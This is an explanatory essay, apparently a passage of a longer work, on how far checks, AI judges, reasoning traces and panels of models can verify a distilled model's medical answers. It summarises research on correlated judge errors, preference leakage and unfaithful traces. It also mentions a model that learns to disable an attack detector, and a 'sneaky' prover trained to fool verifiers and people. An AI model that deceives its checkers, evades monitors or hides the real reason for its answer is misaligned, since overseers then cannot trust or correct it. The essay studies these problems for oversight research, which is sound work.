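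When the answer is a program, the user can run it on inputs for which the right output is known, but passing these tests shows only that the program works on the inputs tested. Suppose the student model writes a dose calculator that multiplies weight in kilograms by 15 and sets no maximum dose. It passes tests for children of 10, 20 and 30 kg, but for an adult of 90 kg it returns 1,350 mg, above the usual single-dose maximum of 1,000 mg. The tests didn't reveal the error because none of them included a heavy patient.

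Proof assistants such as Lean are programs that check every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic. If a proof passes, the theorem follows from its axioms, even if a language model wrote the proof and no human can follow it. No other check is as strict, but a proof can pass even when the theorem isn't what the user meant to prove. Suppose the student model has to prove that a dosing schedule is safe, but mistakenly states the theorem for patients who weigh both less than 40 kg and more than 50 kg. No such patients exist, so the theorem is true and the proof passes, however dangerous the schedule is. Someone still has to read the theorem's statement, though that is much less work than reading the proof.

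A pharmacist who checks the answer against a source learns only whether the two agree. The source may be out of date, or it may describe the average patient when this patient has failing kidneys. If the student model supplies its own reference, the pharmacist has to open it, because language models sometimes cite works that don't exist or don't support the claim.

Review by a second model is popular because it can be used on almost any question, including those with no equation, test or table to check the answer against. A pass shows only that the second model found the answer acceptable, so its value depends on how often that model accepts wrong answers.

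### What a pass is worth

Let $a$ be the share of the student's answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers that pass the check, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that pass. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f}$$

Suppose the student is right 85% of the time and the check passes 95% of right answers. For 1,000 questions:

| Wrong answers that pass | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Accuracy of passed answers |
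|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 808 | 30 | 96% |
| 60% | 808 | 90 | 90% |
| 95% | 808 | 143 | 85% |

In the last row, the check passes right and wrong answers equally often, so a pass is no evidence that the answer is right. A check that passes every plausible-looking answer would pass most right answers, but it would be useless if wrong answers looked just as plausible.

The same calculation works for a single answer. A pass multiplies the odds that the answer is right by $t/f$, which is 4.75 for the stronger check and about 1.6 for the weaker one. If the clinic's "B, 87%" is calibrated, a pass from the stronger check raises the probability to about 97%, above the 95% threshold from the earlier cost example. A pass from the weaker check raises it only to 91%, so the pharmacist should still refer the question. This assumes that the pass rates also hold for answers at that level of confidence. They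 may not, because errors to which the student assigns high confidence may also be more likely to pass the check.

A failed check doesn't reliably show that an answer is wrong. Of the answers rejected by the stronger check, 26% are right, and of those rejected by the weaker check, 41% are right.

The clinic should refer rejected answers instead of having the student try again until one passes. Lu and colleagues tested retrying with up to ten attempts per question. The average improvement across models and tasks was close to what they call verifier gain, the accuracy of passed answers minus the student's own accuracy (11 points and 5 points in the examples above). But retrying can fail badly in a particular case. If the student gives the same answer every time and the checker's verdict varies from run to run, every wrong answer eventually passes by chance, and accuracy falls back to 85%.

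The clinic also has to measure $f$, which requires wrong answers, and a test of 300 questions would give it about 45. If 9 of those passed, the estimate would be 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 34%, which puts the accuracy of passed answers between 94% and 98%. Somebody has to work out the right answers by hand first. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for how AI agents could verify one another's claims, explains that if a model does this instead, its accuracy as a marker needs measuring too, either by tests that miss some errors or by a stronger model whose own accuracy would need measuring.

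### Why a related model is a weak checker

If the second model works out the question for itself and compares answers, it passes a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. So

$$f = P(\text{checker wrong} \mid \text{student wrong}) \times P(\text{same wrong answer} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

Using an unrelated model does not guarantee that both factors are small. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the second factor, how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer, on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

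If a checker is wrong on two-thirds of the questions that the student gets wrong, and gives the student's wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, then $f$ is 40%. Random choice is a fairly low baseline for this agreement because some wrong options are more tempting than others to any reader, so models can share these errors without sharing training data. But the checker won't catch a shared error for the pharmacist, whatever caused it.

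On the larger leaderboard, agreement on errors was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, particularly related ones. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong.

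Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether judges favour similar models more generally. The researchers measured agreement beyond what the models' accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that two models pick the same option if each picks according to its own probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same chance for unrelated models that are equally accurate. For example, suppose two models each give the right option a probability of 0.8 on questions with three options. Unrelated models with that accuracy would agree on the right option with probability 0.64 and on the same wrong one with probability 0.02, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.66. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.83, $\kappa_p$ is 0.5, halfway between unrelated and identical.

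Nine judges then graded free-text answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this correlation was justified, since models similar to an accurate judge tend to be accurate too. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

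One of their examples shows how large $f$ can get. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right, although the small model scored only 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions. If its free-text accuracy was about the same, the judge must have passed at least half of its wrong answers. The judge marked 67% of a Llama model's answers as right, and that model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version, so the same arithmetic gives a minimum of about a third. These are lower limits, so they don't prove that the judge was more lenient with the Qwen model, but they do make a value of 60% plausible for a related checker.

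Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. If that continues, a better checker will make fewer errors, but other models will be more likely to share the ones it does make.

The evidence closest to the clinic's case comes from Lu and colleagues, who grouped four of the students that DeepSeek distilled from R1 into one "DeepSeek" family. These siblings were most useful when they checked models from other families, less useful when they checked one another, and nearly useless when they checked themselves. Larger siblings were often more likely to accept another sibling's wrong answers. Part of the reason may be that these students already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 73% of their responses, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5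 models. Lu and colleagues counted Qwen2.5 as a separate family although DeepSeek built the four students on it, so an unrelated checker may do better than their cross-family results suggest.

The teacher itself, as with referrals, cannot catch errors that its student copied from it.

### Judges that favour their own students

A related judge has another weakness when it grades essays or advice, which can't be graded by matching answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write responses to 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small Mistral model on each set of responses, so the three students differed only in their teacher. The three teachers then judged the students' responses in pairs. The researchers repeated the experiment with a Qwen model as the student.

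The score for each pair of teachers measured how much higher a student's win rate was when its own teacher was the judge than its average under both judges, as a percentage of that average. If each teacher preferred its own student in 60% of comparisons and the other teacher's student in 40%, each student's average would be 50% and the score would be 20%.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
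|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The last row may be less reassuring than it looks, because the score compares the two judges with each other. If GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both favour the same style of answer, the score could still be zero.

The bias weakened when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. For the first pair of teachers and the Mistral students, it fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the teachers' series, and to 2.8% when they were older models from the same companies. It grew steadily with the share of training data that came from the teacher, with no safe threshold. The bias favored the smallest students most, which is a problem for distillation because its students are usually small. The reason may be that small students pick up a teacher's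 format more easily than its substance.

The judges did not seem to recognise their students. When asked directly, they did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse, although a small classifier could tell the three students' responses apart 82% of the time. Style and formatting explain part of the judges' bias. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, the score for one pair of teachers fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Paraphrasing did not help on a set of human-labelled comparisons, but measuring the judge's bias on separate examples and correcting for it reduced the imbalance in its errors there from 17.8 to 7.3.

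Preference leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. A student model that returns a single letter has hardly any style for a judge to favour, so shared errors should worry the clinic more. Preference leakage matters more if the vendor advertises its students' written advice using scores from the model that trained those students.

### Asking more judges

Two independent checks of the stronger kind would raise the accuracy of answers that pass both to 99%. A clinic might therefore hope to outvote shared errors with a panel of models, but panels turn out to be much smaller than they look. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 sentence pairs as "follows", "contradicts" or "neither". The right label was the majority choice of 100 people. With $k$ judges and an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between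 their errors, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges of this kind cannot raise that number above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of them. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

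Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a "wrong" verdict may just be the view of a large minority of people. However, Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0, on a task where judges choose the better of two responses. The human annotators were not fully independent either, but they scored between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same measure.

Other experiments in 2026 also found that judges share errors, though to differing degrees. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent votes, and neither model family nor prompt style explained the shared errors. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries made of one Qwen3 model asked repeatedly. Nine such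 votes are worth barely more than one by Kohli's formula, so asking the same model again does not provide a new independent test, as drawing another random column does in Freivalds' method.

Weighting the judges' votes helps a little. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reports that giving less weight to judges that depend on each other is more accurate than taking a simple majority. The established weighting methods Kohli tried recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even with access to the right answers.

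It seems better to add a different kind of evidence. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a system that estimates when a panel is likely to approve a false claim unanimously, and sends those approvals to be checked against sources. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) adds that an average such as $n_{\text{eff}}$ can hide the value of an extra check that matters only on the few questions where one vote decides the result. An interaction table might be such a check, adding nothing on most of the clinic's questions but settling the few that involve warfarin.

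The clinic could also have a pharmacist audit some of the approved answers. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) compares the options in a simulation. With one cheap verifier, the error rate could not fall below 25%. Perfect audits of a random 40% of items lowered that minimum only to 22%, because most of the audited items were ones the verifier already judged well. Four verifiers with independent blind spots lowered it to 14%, but the other studies show that real models rarely have them. Auditing the answers on which the verifier is least certain might work better than auditing at random, though nobody has tested this on real models in that setting.

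### When the answer is not enough

All these checks work only if an answer can be judged on its own. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that some answers cannot be judged this way, and that distillation makes the problem worse. His argument comes from iterated distillation and amplification, a plan for training advanced AI.

A pharmacist who wants to know whether a patient's 12 medicines are safe together can ask a model about each of the 66 pairs and combine the answers. This is called amplification. It is slow, but a person who can call a model many times can do more than either could alone, and can inspect every intermediate answer. Distillation then trains a new model to give the slow process's conclusion directly. The new model becomes the assistant in the next round, where the pharmacist can take on harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

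Each distillation replaces a slow process that people can inspect with a fast one that they can't. If the developer trains the fast model by reinforcement learning, an overseer has to score its answers, and the scores are only as good as the overseer's understanding. The informed oversight problem is how to give the overseer all the relevant information the model has. In Christiano's example, a model defends a computer network. The overseer may see every bit the model sends without noticing that one harmless-looking sequence opens the network to attack. If the overseer rewards the model whenever no attack is visible, the model may learn to disable the attack detector.

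Christiano argues that a model would lose out to less careful rivals if the overseer gave a low score to anything they didn't understand, because some actions are good for reasons that are very hard to discover. If the model is asked to explain itself, its explanation may leave out exactly what is wrong with the answer, and some of what the model has learned consists of complicated patterns in its training data that no short explanation conveys. An action's past success isn't enough either, because the model may have information about why the action only seemed to work.

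The clinic's student model learned by imitating its teacher's answers, so nobody had to score its own attempts during training. That removes much of the difficulty, including most of the incentive to deceive an overseer. The pharmacist still has to judge the answer to the warfarin question, but it is right or wrong however the model produced it. Since the pharmacist can check it against the interaction table, the argument needs a better example.

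Christiano's early example was plagiarism. Suppose the clinic asks a model for an original leaflet about warfarin. The pharmacist can check that the leaflet is clear and accurate, but cannot tell from the text alone whether it is original. Checking is usually easier than solving, but here it is harder, because ruling out copying means searching everything the model might have read, while copying takes only one source. A search engine or a copy of the training data would catch a copied paragraph, but would be much less reliable against a close paraphrase. In the extreme case, two people could write the same sentence, one by copying and one independently, and examining the sentence would not reveal who copied.

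So the argument holds for qualities that depend on how an answer was produced, such as originality and randomness. If the clinic asks for a random selection of patients to audit, any list of names could have been picked at random or rigged. For questions of fact, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that checking can be too much work for the overseer, which better checks might solve.

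### Supervising steps and training for checkability

One reply is process supervision, or scoring each step of a solution instead of only the result. In the example of the 12 medicines, the pharmacist would mark each of the 66 smaller answers. This catches a model that reaches the right conclusion through two errors that cancel, and it locates the first error in a wrong solution. It is also expensive, as Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* about earlier work at OpenAI, in which people marked mathematical solutions step by step.

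With distillation, a more basic limit is that a student giving only answers has no steps to supervise. Process supervision can still improve the slow process before a developer distils it, but good steps there support trust in the student only through the argument from inheritance. A student that does write steps may not write faithful ones, and checking that requires an audit of the written reasoning. For example, a model that plagiarises a memorised passage may write no step in which the copying occurs.

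Kirchner and colleagues take a different approach, which is to train a model to write solutions that are easy to check. They call this quality legibility. It does not require the solution to describe how the model really reasoned, only that a reader can tell whether the solution is correct. Their method is a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a smaller verifier, which estimates whether each solution is right. The ideal outcome has two properties:

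- Completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family and school arithmetic problems with known answers. In each round, they first trained the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds. Then they used reinforcement learning to train the prover in two roles. The helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that did. They designed the reward so that the helpful prover would always score higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one, however convincing, and the sneaky prover the reverse.

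Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool. People who had limited time to check the solutions also got better at judging the helpful prover's work, although nobody had trained the prover to please people. They got worse at judging the sneaky prover's work, whose flaws became subtler. The transfer to people is the most valuable result, but the same training also produces a model that is good at deceiving them. The verifier's soundness applies only to the kinds of attack that the researchers tried.

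A prover trained only for correct answers was more accurate than the helpful prover, but people found its solutions hard to check. The helpful prover still became more accurate than it was before training. Kirchner and colleagues call the gap in accuracy between the two provers a "legibility tax."

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A fixed model solves the problem, and a second model, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. The system's accuracy did not fall, and the solutions appeared easier to follow, but people have not yet tested them. The paper suggests that the original tax may also have arisen because the prover had no room to reason before writing its solution.

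A translator could in principle work for a student that gives only answers. It would have to construct an argument for each answer without access to how the student reached it, so the argument wouldn't be evidence of the student's reasoning. The argument could still be a good check on the answer, because a valid proof establishes its conclusion whoever wrote it. For the warfarin question, the translator could point to the right entry in the interaction table instead of giving a proof. The pharmacist can read the entry in a minute and use it to check the answer, whether or not the student ever used it.

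## When the distilled model writes out its reasoning

Suppose the vendor also sells a version of the clinic's student model that it trained on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. When the pharmacist types in the warfarin question, this version shows seven short steps above its answer, B. The steps sound like the work of a competent colleague. Most people would trust the answer more after reading them, but whether they should depends on what is good about the steps.

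### Three properties of a trace

The steps of a trace can be true, the trace can be faithful, and a reader may be able to follow it. A trace can have any two of these properties without the third. In these invented examples, the student answers ibuprofen every time, which is correct:

- The student writes that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin because it stops the liver from making working clotting factors. That is what warfarin does, whereas ibuprofen interferes with platelets and irritates the stomach. If the student chose ibuprofen because of this mix-up, its trace is faithful and easy to follow, but false.
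- The student explains the effects on platelets and the stomach correctly, but it chose ibuprofen because the pharmacist had mentioned that a colleague suspected ibuprofen. The trace is true and easy to follow, but not faithful.
- The student compares the three drugs over and over for 6,000 tokens. Every step is true and contributes to the answer, but the pharmacist gives up after the first page.

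Reading a trace shows only whether it is easy to follow. The pharmacist needs medical knowledge or a reference book to check whether the steps are true, and somebody has to run experiments on the model to find out whether the trace is faithful.

### Better answers from worse steps

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether distillation improves a student's reasoning steps as well as its answers. The teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2, and the student was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The researchers fine-tuned the student on reasoning that the teacher had written for MedQA, a collection of questions from American medical licensing exams. They then gave 1,273 new MedQA questions to the student and to the original Qwen3 model, and sampled 64 responses to each question.

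They checked the steps in one response per question. A program split the trace into at most 12 steps, and another language model, Kimi-K2.6, judged each step separately. The judge saw the question, the options, the right answer and a single step, so a persuasive argument elsewhere in the trace could not help a false step to pass. Its instructions were to ignore tone, fluency and confidence, and to label the step correct, wrong or uncertain. The error rate leaves out the uncertain steps:

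$$\text{step error rate} = \frac{n_{\text{wrong}}}{n_{\text{wrong}} + n_{\text{correct}}}$$

| | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one answer per question | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy by majority vote over 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Step error rate | 30.6% | 50.3% |

The teacher's own step error rate was 17.3%, so the student did not simply copy its teacher's mistakes. By the judge's count, the average trace contained 5.6 true steps and 2.4 false ones before distillation, and 3.2 of each afterwards. The student wrote about a third more false steps, but the drop in true steps was larger.

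The answers can improve while the steps get worse because, as Jiang and colleagues found, distillation mostly promoted answers the student was already giving. On 196 questions, the right option was the second most common among the student's 64 answers before distillation. After distillation, it became the most common on 123 of them. On average, the share of the 64 answers that were right rose by less than five percentage points, but the accuracy of the most common answer rose by almost ten, because a small shift is enough to change the winner of a close vote. A pharmacist who asks only once would get the smaller gain.

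Even on the 784 questions that both versions answered correctly in the trace examined, the step error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. The student can make a false step and still answer correctly, because the step may concern an option it would have rejected anyway, or a later step may make up for it.

This matters to developers too, because they often collect a teacher's traces and keep only those that end in the right answer. These results suggest that this filter would let many false steps through. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another problem that the filter misses. If the teacher is given the right answer before it writes a trace, it tends to state the answer early instead of deriving it. Students trained on such traces scored 16.2 points lower on a mathematics test than students whose teacher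 had not been given the answers, with otherwise identical training. Instructing the teacher to derive the answer first recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

### Whether the judge produced the result

An AI judge decided which steps were false, so the increase could come from the judge's habits. The original model often wrote numbered lists, for example, while the distilled student wrote smoother prose. Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison in several ways:

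| Check | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| The judge does not see the right answer | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Original's steps rewritten as prose, student's as a numbered outline | 26.1% | 47.7% |
| Both traces split into groups of sentences | 60.1% | 77.5% |
| A clinician judges instead of a model | 27.4% | 40.7% |

The sentence groups have high error rates because each can contain several claims, any of which may be false. The increase also appeared when the researchers examined three more traces for each of 200 questions, so an unlucky choice of trace does not explain it.

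The clinician's audit is the only check that does not rely on a language model's judgement. The clinician labelled 150 steps without knowing which model had written them, and found errors in 2.4% of the teacher's (the percentages are adjusted for how the researchers chose the steps). If each model supplied about 50 steps, chance could fairly easily explain the 13-point difference between the two versions of the student, but not the gap between student and teacher. The audit supports the direction of the main result, but could not have established it alone.

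Two other AI judges, GLM-4-32B and Hunyuan-A13B, also found more errors after distillation, but their support is weaker than it seems because they left more than half of the steps unlabeled. If every step a judge left unlabeled were true, the increase would shrink to 1.6 points for GLM and a quarter of a point for Hunyuan, but would still be 18 points for Kimi. The size of the effect therefore depends almost entirely on Kimi's labels.

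Jiang and colleagues warn against reading the rates as the true share of false steps. The distilled student's rate was 50.3% with Kimi as the judge, but 17.3% with GLM, which had the same instructions and judged 500 of the questions. The claim is only that the same judge, applying the same rules to the same questions, finds more errors after distillation than before.

The study's error rates need careful interpretation because showing the judge the right answer may have inflated some of them. Steps that proposed or compared possible diagnoses seemed to suffer most, with error rates rising from 31.1% before distillation to 61.8% after it. When the judge could not see the right answer, the rise was from 33.2% to 43.3%, which could have been due to chance. The judge that saw the answer may have marked a diagnosis as false merely because it was not the final one, although considering a diagnosis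 before rejecting it is good practice.

A reader would get little warning of the change, because the share of cautious wording rose only from 0.40 to 0.42. Steps with words such as "may" or "likely" were still about 24 points more likely to be false than steps without them, so caution remained a useful sign within a trace. But the steps without such words had also become less reliable, and nothing in their wording showed it. The calibration figures improved, which doesn't contradict this because they measure confidence in the answer, not in the steps.

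### Where the effect disappears

Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other students, other teachers and other questions. These are the main results, with Kimi as the judge:

| Student and questions | Accuracy | Step error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters, MedQA | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, MedQA | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, MedQA | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
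| Qwen3, 8 billion, MedMCQA (another medical set) | 59.6% → 59.4% | 32.2% → 49.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |
| Mistral, 7 billion, MedQA | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |

The reasoning steps also got worse in larger student models, though by less. On MedMCQA, the steps got worse even though the answers did not improve, so the decline is not a trade-off for higher accuracy. A weaker teacher, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, produced a smaller gain in accuracy and a smaller increase in reasoning errors.

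The effect disappeared on ARC-Challenge. The original model already answered most of these questions correctly, and a school science answer usually needs only a short explanation closely tied to it. The error rate fell by 0.6 points when averaged over all steps, but rose by 1.1 points when every question counted equally.

Mistral's steps appeared to improve after distillation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model was so weak at first that it learned some missing medical knowledge from the teacher's traces. That may be right, but Kimi left 14.9% of the distilled Mistral's steps unlabeled, compared with 0.1% of the original's. If all the unlabeled steps were false, the error rate would be about 57% both before and after distillation. The safer conclusion is that distillation did not clearly make Mistral's steps worse.

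Jiang and colleagues propose that reasoning steps get worse when the answer reveals little about the reasoning and the student can imitate an expert's manner without having the expert's knowledge. The answer to a medical exam question is one of four or five letters, but the explanation may contain a dozen claims about symptoms, tests and drugs that a correct letter does not confirm. The proposal fits the medical and school science results, and the warfarin question clearly carries this risk. It is still a hypothesis, because the researchers did not find what in the training causes the errors.

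The mathematics result is harder to interpret. On school arithmetic, the student's step error rate rose from 6.7% to 11.3% after distillation, while accuracy stayed at about 92%. Jiang and colleagues do not count this as a repetition of the medical result, because the teacher got 8.8% of its steps wrong, more than the original student did, and the distilled student may have learned its errors from the teacher. A sceptic could equally call it a milder case of the same problem.

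### Correct steps before wrong answers

The reverse combination also occurs. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, chose questions whose steps a program can check, so they didn't need an AI judge. One set of questions, CoTemp QA, lists a person's jobs with their dates and asks, for example, who else employed the person while they worked at a certain university. The trace has two steps: first the relation between the two periods, such as one falling within the other, and then a quote of the list entry that answers the question.

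The researchers fine-tuned two small students, with 1.7 billion parameters (Qwen) and 1 billion (Llama). Some copies trained on correct traces. Others trained on traces in which the researchers had deliberately put the wrong relation and the wrong entry, always followed by the right answer. The accuracies on new questions were:

| Training text | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 60.3% | 44.7% |
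| Correct traces and correct answers | 52.9% | 39.6% |
| Wrong traces and correct answers | 63.9% | 45.6% |

Training on nonsense did no harm here, while training on correct steps lowered the score by several points. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the student learned the structure of the traces but not their meaning. The ranking differed in other experiments. Correct traces did best on questions people had typed into Bing. Answers alone did best on a set of simple reading puzzles, and also on CoTemp QA when the student was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Wrong traces did worst in that last case. Still, the experiments show that a student can learn to give correct answers without learning correct steps.

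A correct trace did not guarantee a correct answer either. The paper reports that on CoTemp QA, after training on correct traces, correct traces preceded wrong answers in 43% of cases for Qwen and up to 52% for Llama. These must be shares of the correct traces, not of all questions, since Llama got even the relation right on only 39% of questions. If so, Qwen was right 57% of the time after a correct trace, compared with 53% overall, and Llama 48% of the time, compared with 40% overall. A correct trace made a correct answer only somewhat more likely, even though the model had just quoted the entry containing the answer.

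The paper's headline figure is 28%, the share of test problems on which a correct trace led to a correct answer. This seems to be a share of all problems, including the many with a wrong trace, so it probably understates how often correct traces lead to correct answers.

Bhambri and colleagues go further and argue that the correctness of the trace and of the answer are statistically independent, because their test found no significant connection. But they tested only students that had learned from wrong traces, where nobody would expect much of a connection, and failing to detect a connection does not prove that none exists. Kalwar and colleagues, from the same research group, claimed more broadly that a trace's correctness has no causal connection with the answer's. The evidence here supports only a weaker claim, that the connection can be loose, especially in small students with formulaic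 traces.

In the medical study, false steps were fairly strongly connected to wrong answers. On questions that both versions of the student got wrong, 74.8% of the distilled student's steps were false, twice the rate on questions that both got right. Some of that difference probably comes from the judge, which had the right answer and could easily mark a step false because it led to a different answer.

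A student that writes longer traces can also reach the right answer and then abandon it. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students had answered correctly before distillation and got wrong afterwards. On some of them, the distilled student worked out the right answer, began an unnecessary check with a phrase such as "Wait, let me verify", and switched to a wrong one. Given the same opening text, the teacher kept the right answer 89–95% of the time, so the student knew enough to answer but had not learned when to stop. The paper looked only at questions where distillation had done damage, so it does not show how common this is.

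### Traces that readers can follow

Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate traces for questions about overlapping jobs and positions. Each person saw five questions with one kind of trace, and 25 people rated each kind. One group read traces in the style of DeepSeek-R1, which mull over every entry in the list at length. Two groups read summaries of such traces, or explanations that another model had written afterwards. The last group read the correct two-step traces. The ratings run from 1 to 5:

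| Statement or question | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Two-step traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| The reasoning is consistent with the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

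(The paper calls these figures medians, but they are more likely averages, since the median of 25 people's ratings over five questions could not be 3.46.)

For three of the four student models in this part of the study, training on the R1 traces, which readers found hardest to follow, gave the highest accuracy, while training on the two-step traces, which readers liked best, gave the lowest. The same group's companion paper, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), reports the same ratings, so it is not independent confirmation. The pattern still makes sense, because long exploratory text gives a student more to learn from and more room to work through a problem, but someone looking for a single date has to read all of it.

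A vendor who trains a student model for accuracy may therefore end up with reasoning traces that few pharmacists will read to the end. The natural remedy is to show pharmacists something else, such as a summary, but then they are no longer reading the trace.

The ratings measure readers' impressions, and even the statement about understanding why the model reached its conclusion does not measure faithfulness. No group rated the deliberately wrong two-step traces, which have the same wording and length as the correct ones. A reader who did not look back at the list would therefore presumably find the wrong ones just as easy to follow.

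### What a trace leaves out

Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody has a full account of how a large model reached its answer. Researchers therefore try to influence the answer themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

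Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, ran this test on three of the students that DeepSeek distilled from R1. One hint was a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is, say, D. The other was a piece of computer formatting before the question that appeared to contain the answer. The researchers counted a trace as faithful only if it gave the hint as a reason for the answer. Mentioning the hint in passing was not enough. The scores below are the share of changed answers with a faithful trace, corrected for answers that would have changed anyway:

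| Model | Professor: common sense | Professor: science | Formatting: common sense | Formatting: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| QwQ, 32 billion (not distilled) | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion (not distilled) | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

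The distilled students mentioned the professor about as often as the other reasoning models did, which in most cases was less than half the time. The two smaller students almost never mentioned the formatting. If the clinic's software added an old answer from the patient's record above each question, students like these might follow that answer and give only medical reasons.

An unfaithful trace can still help the student reach its answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked each model for an answer before the trace and again after every step. The distilled students changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with about 25% for ordinary chat models and for the other reasoning models. The 32-billion-parameter student answered 19% of common-sense questions correctly without its trace, which is no better than guessing among five options, and 86% with it.

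Some of that gap may come from the unfamiliar situation of answering without a trace. On reading questions from the American law school admission test, the same student scored 86% with or without one. But Jiang and colleagues also found that their medical student model relied on its trace more after distillation. Before writing anything, it gave its eventual answer an average probability of 0.64, down from 0.75 in the original model, and it settled on that answer later in the trace.

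A distilled student's trace often affects its answer but can still leave out the decisive reason. Lewis-Lim and colleagues saw this in the two smaller students, where the probability of the hinted option rose step by step over the trace, though the text never mentioned the hint. In QwQ, by contrast, confidence in the hinted answer was high from the start and stayed there, even when the trace explicitly attributed the answer to the hint. Deleting or altering steps to see whether the answer changes is therefore not a sufficient test of faithfulness, because it shows only whether the text influences the answer.

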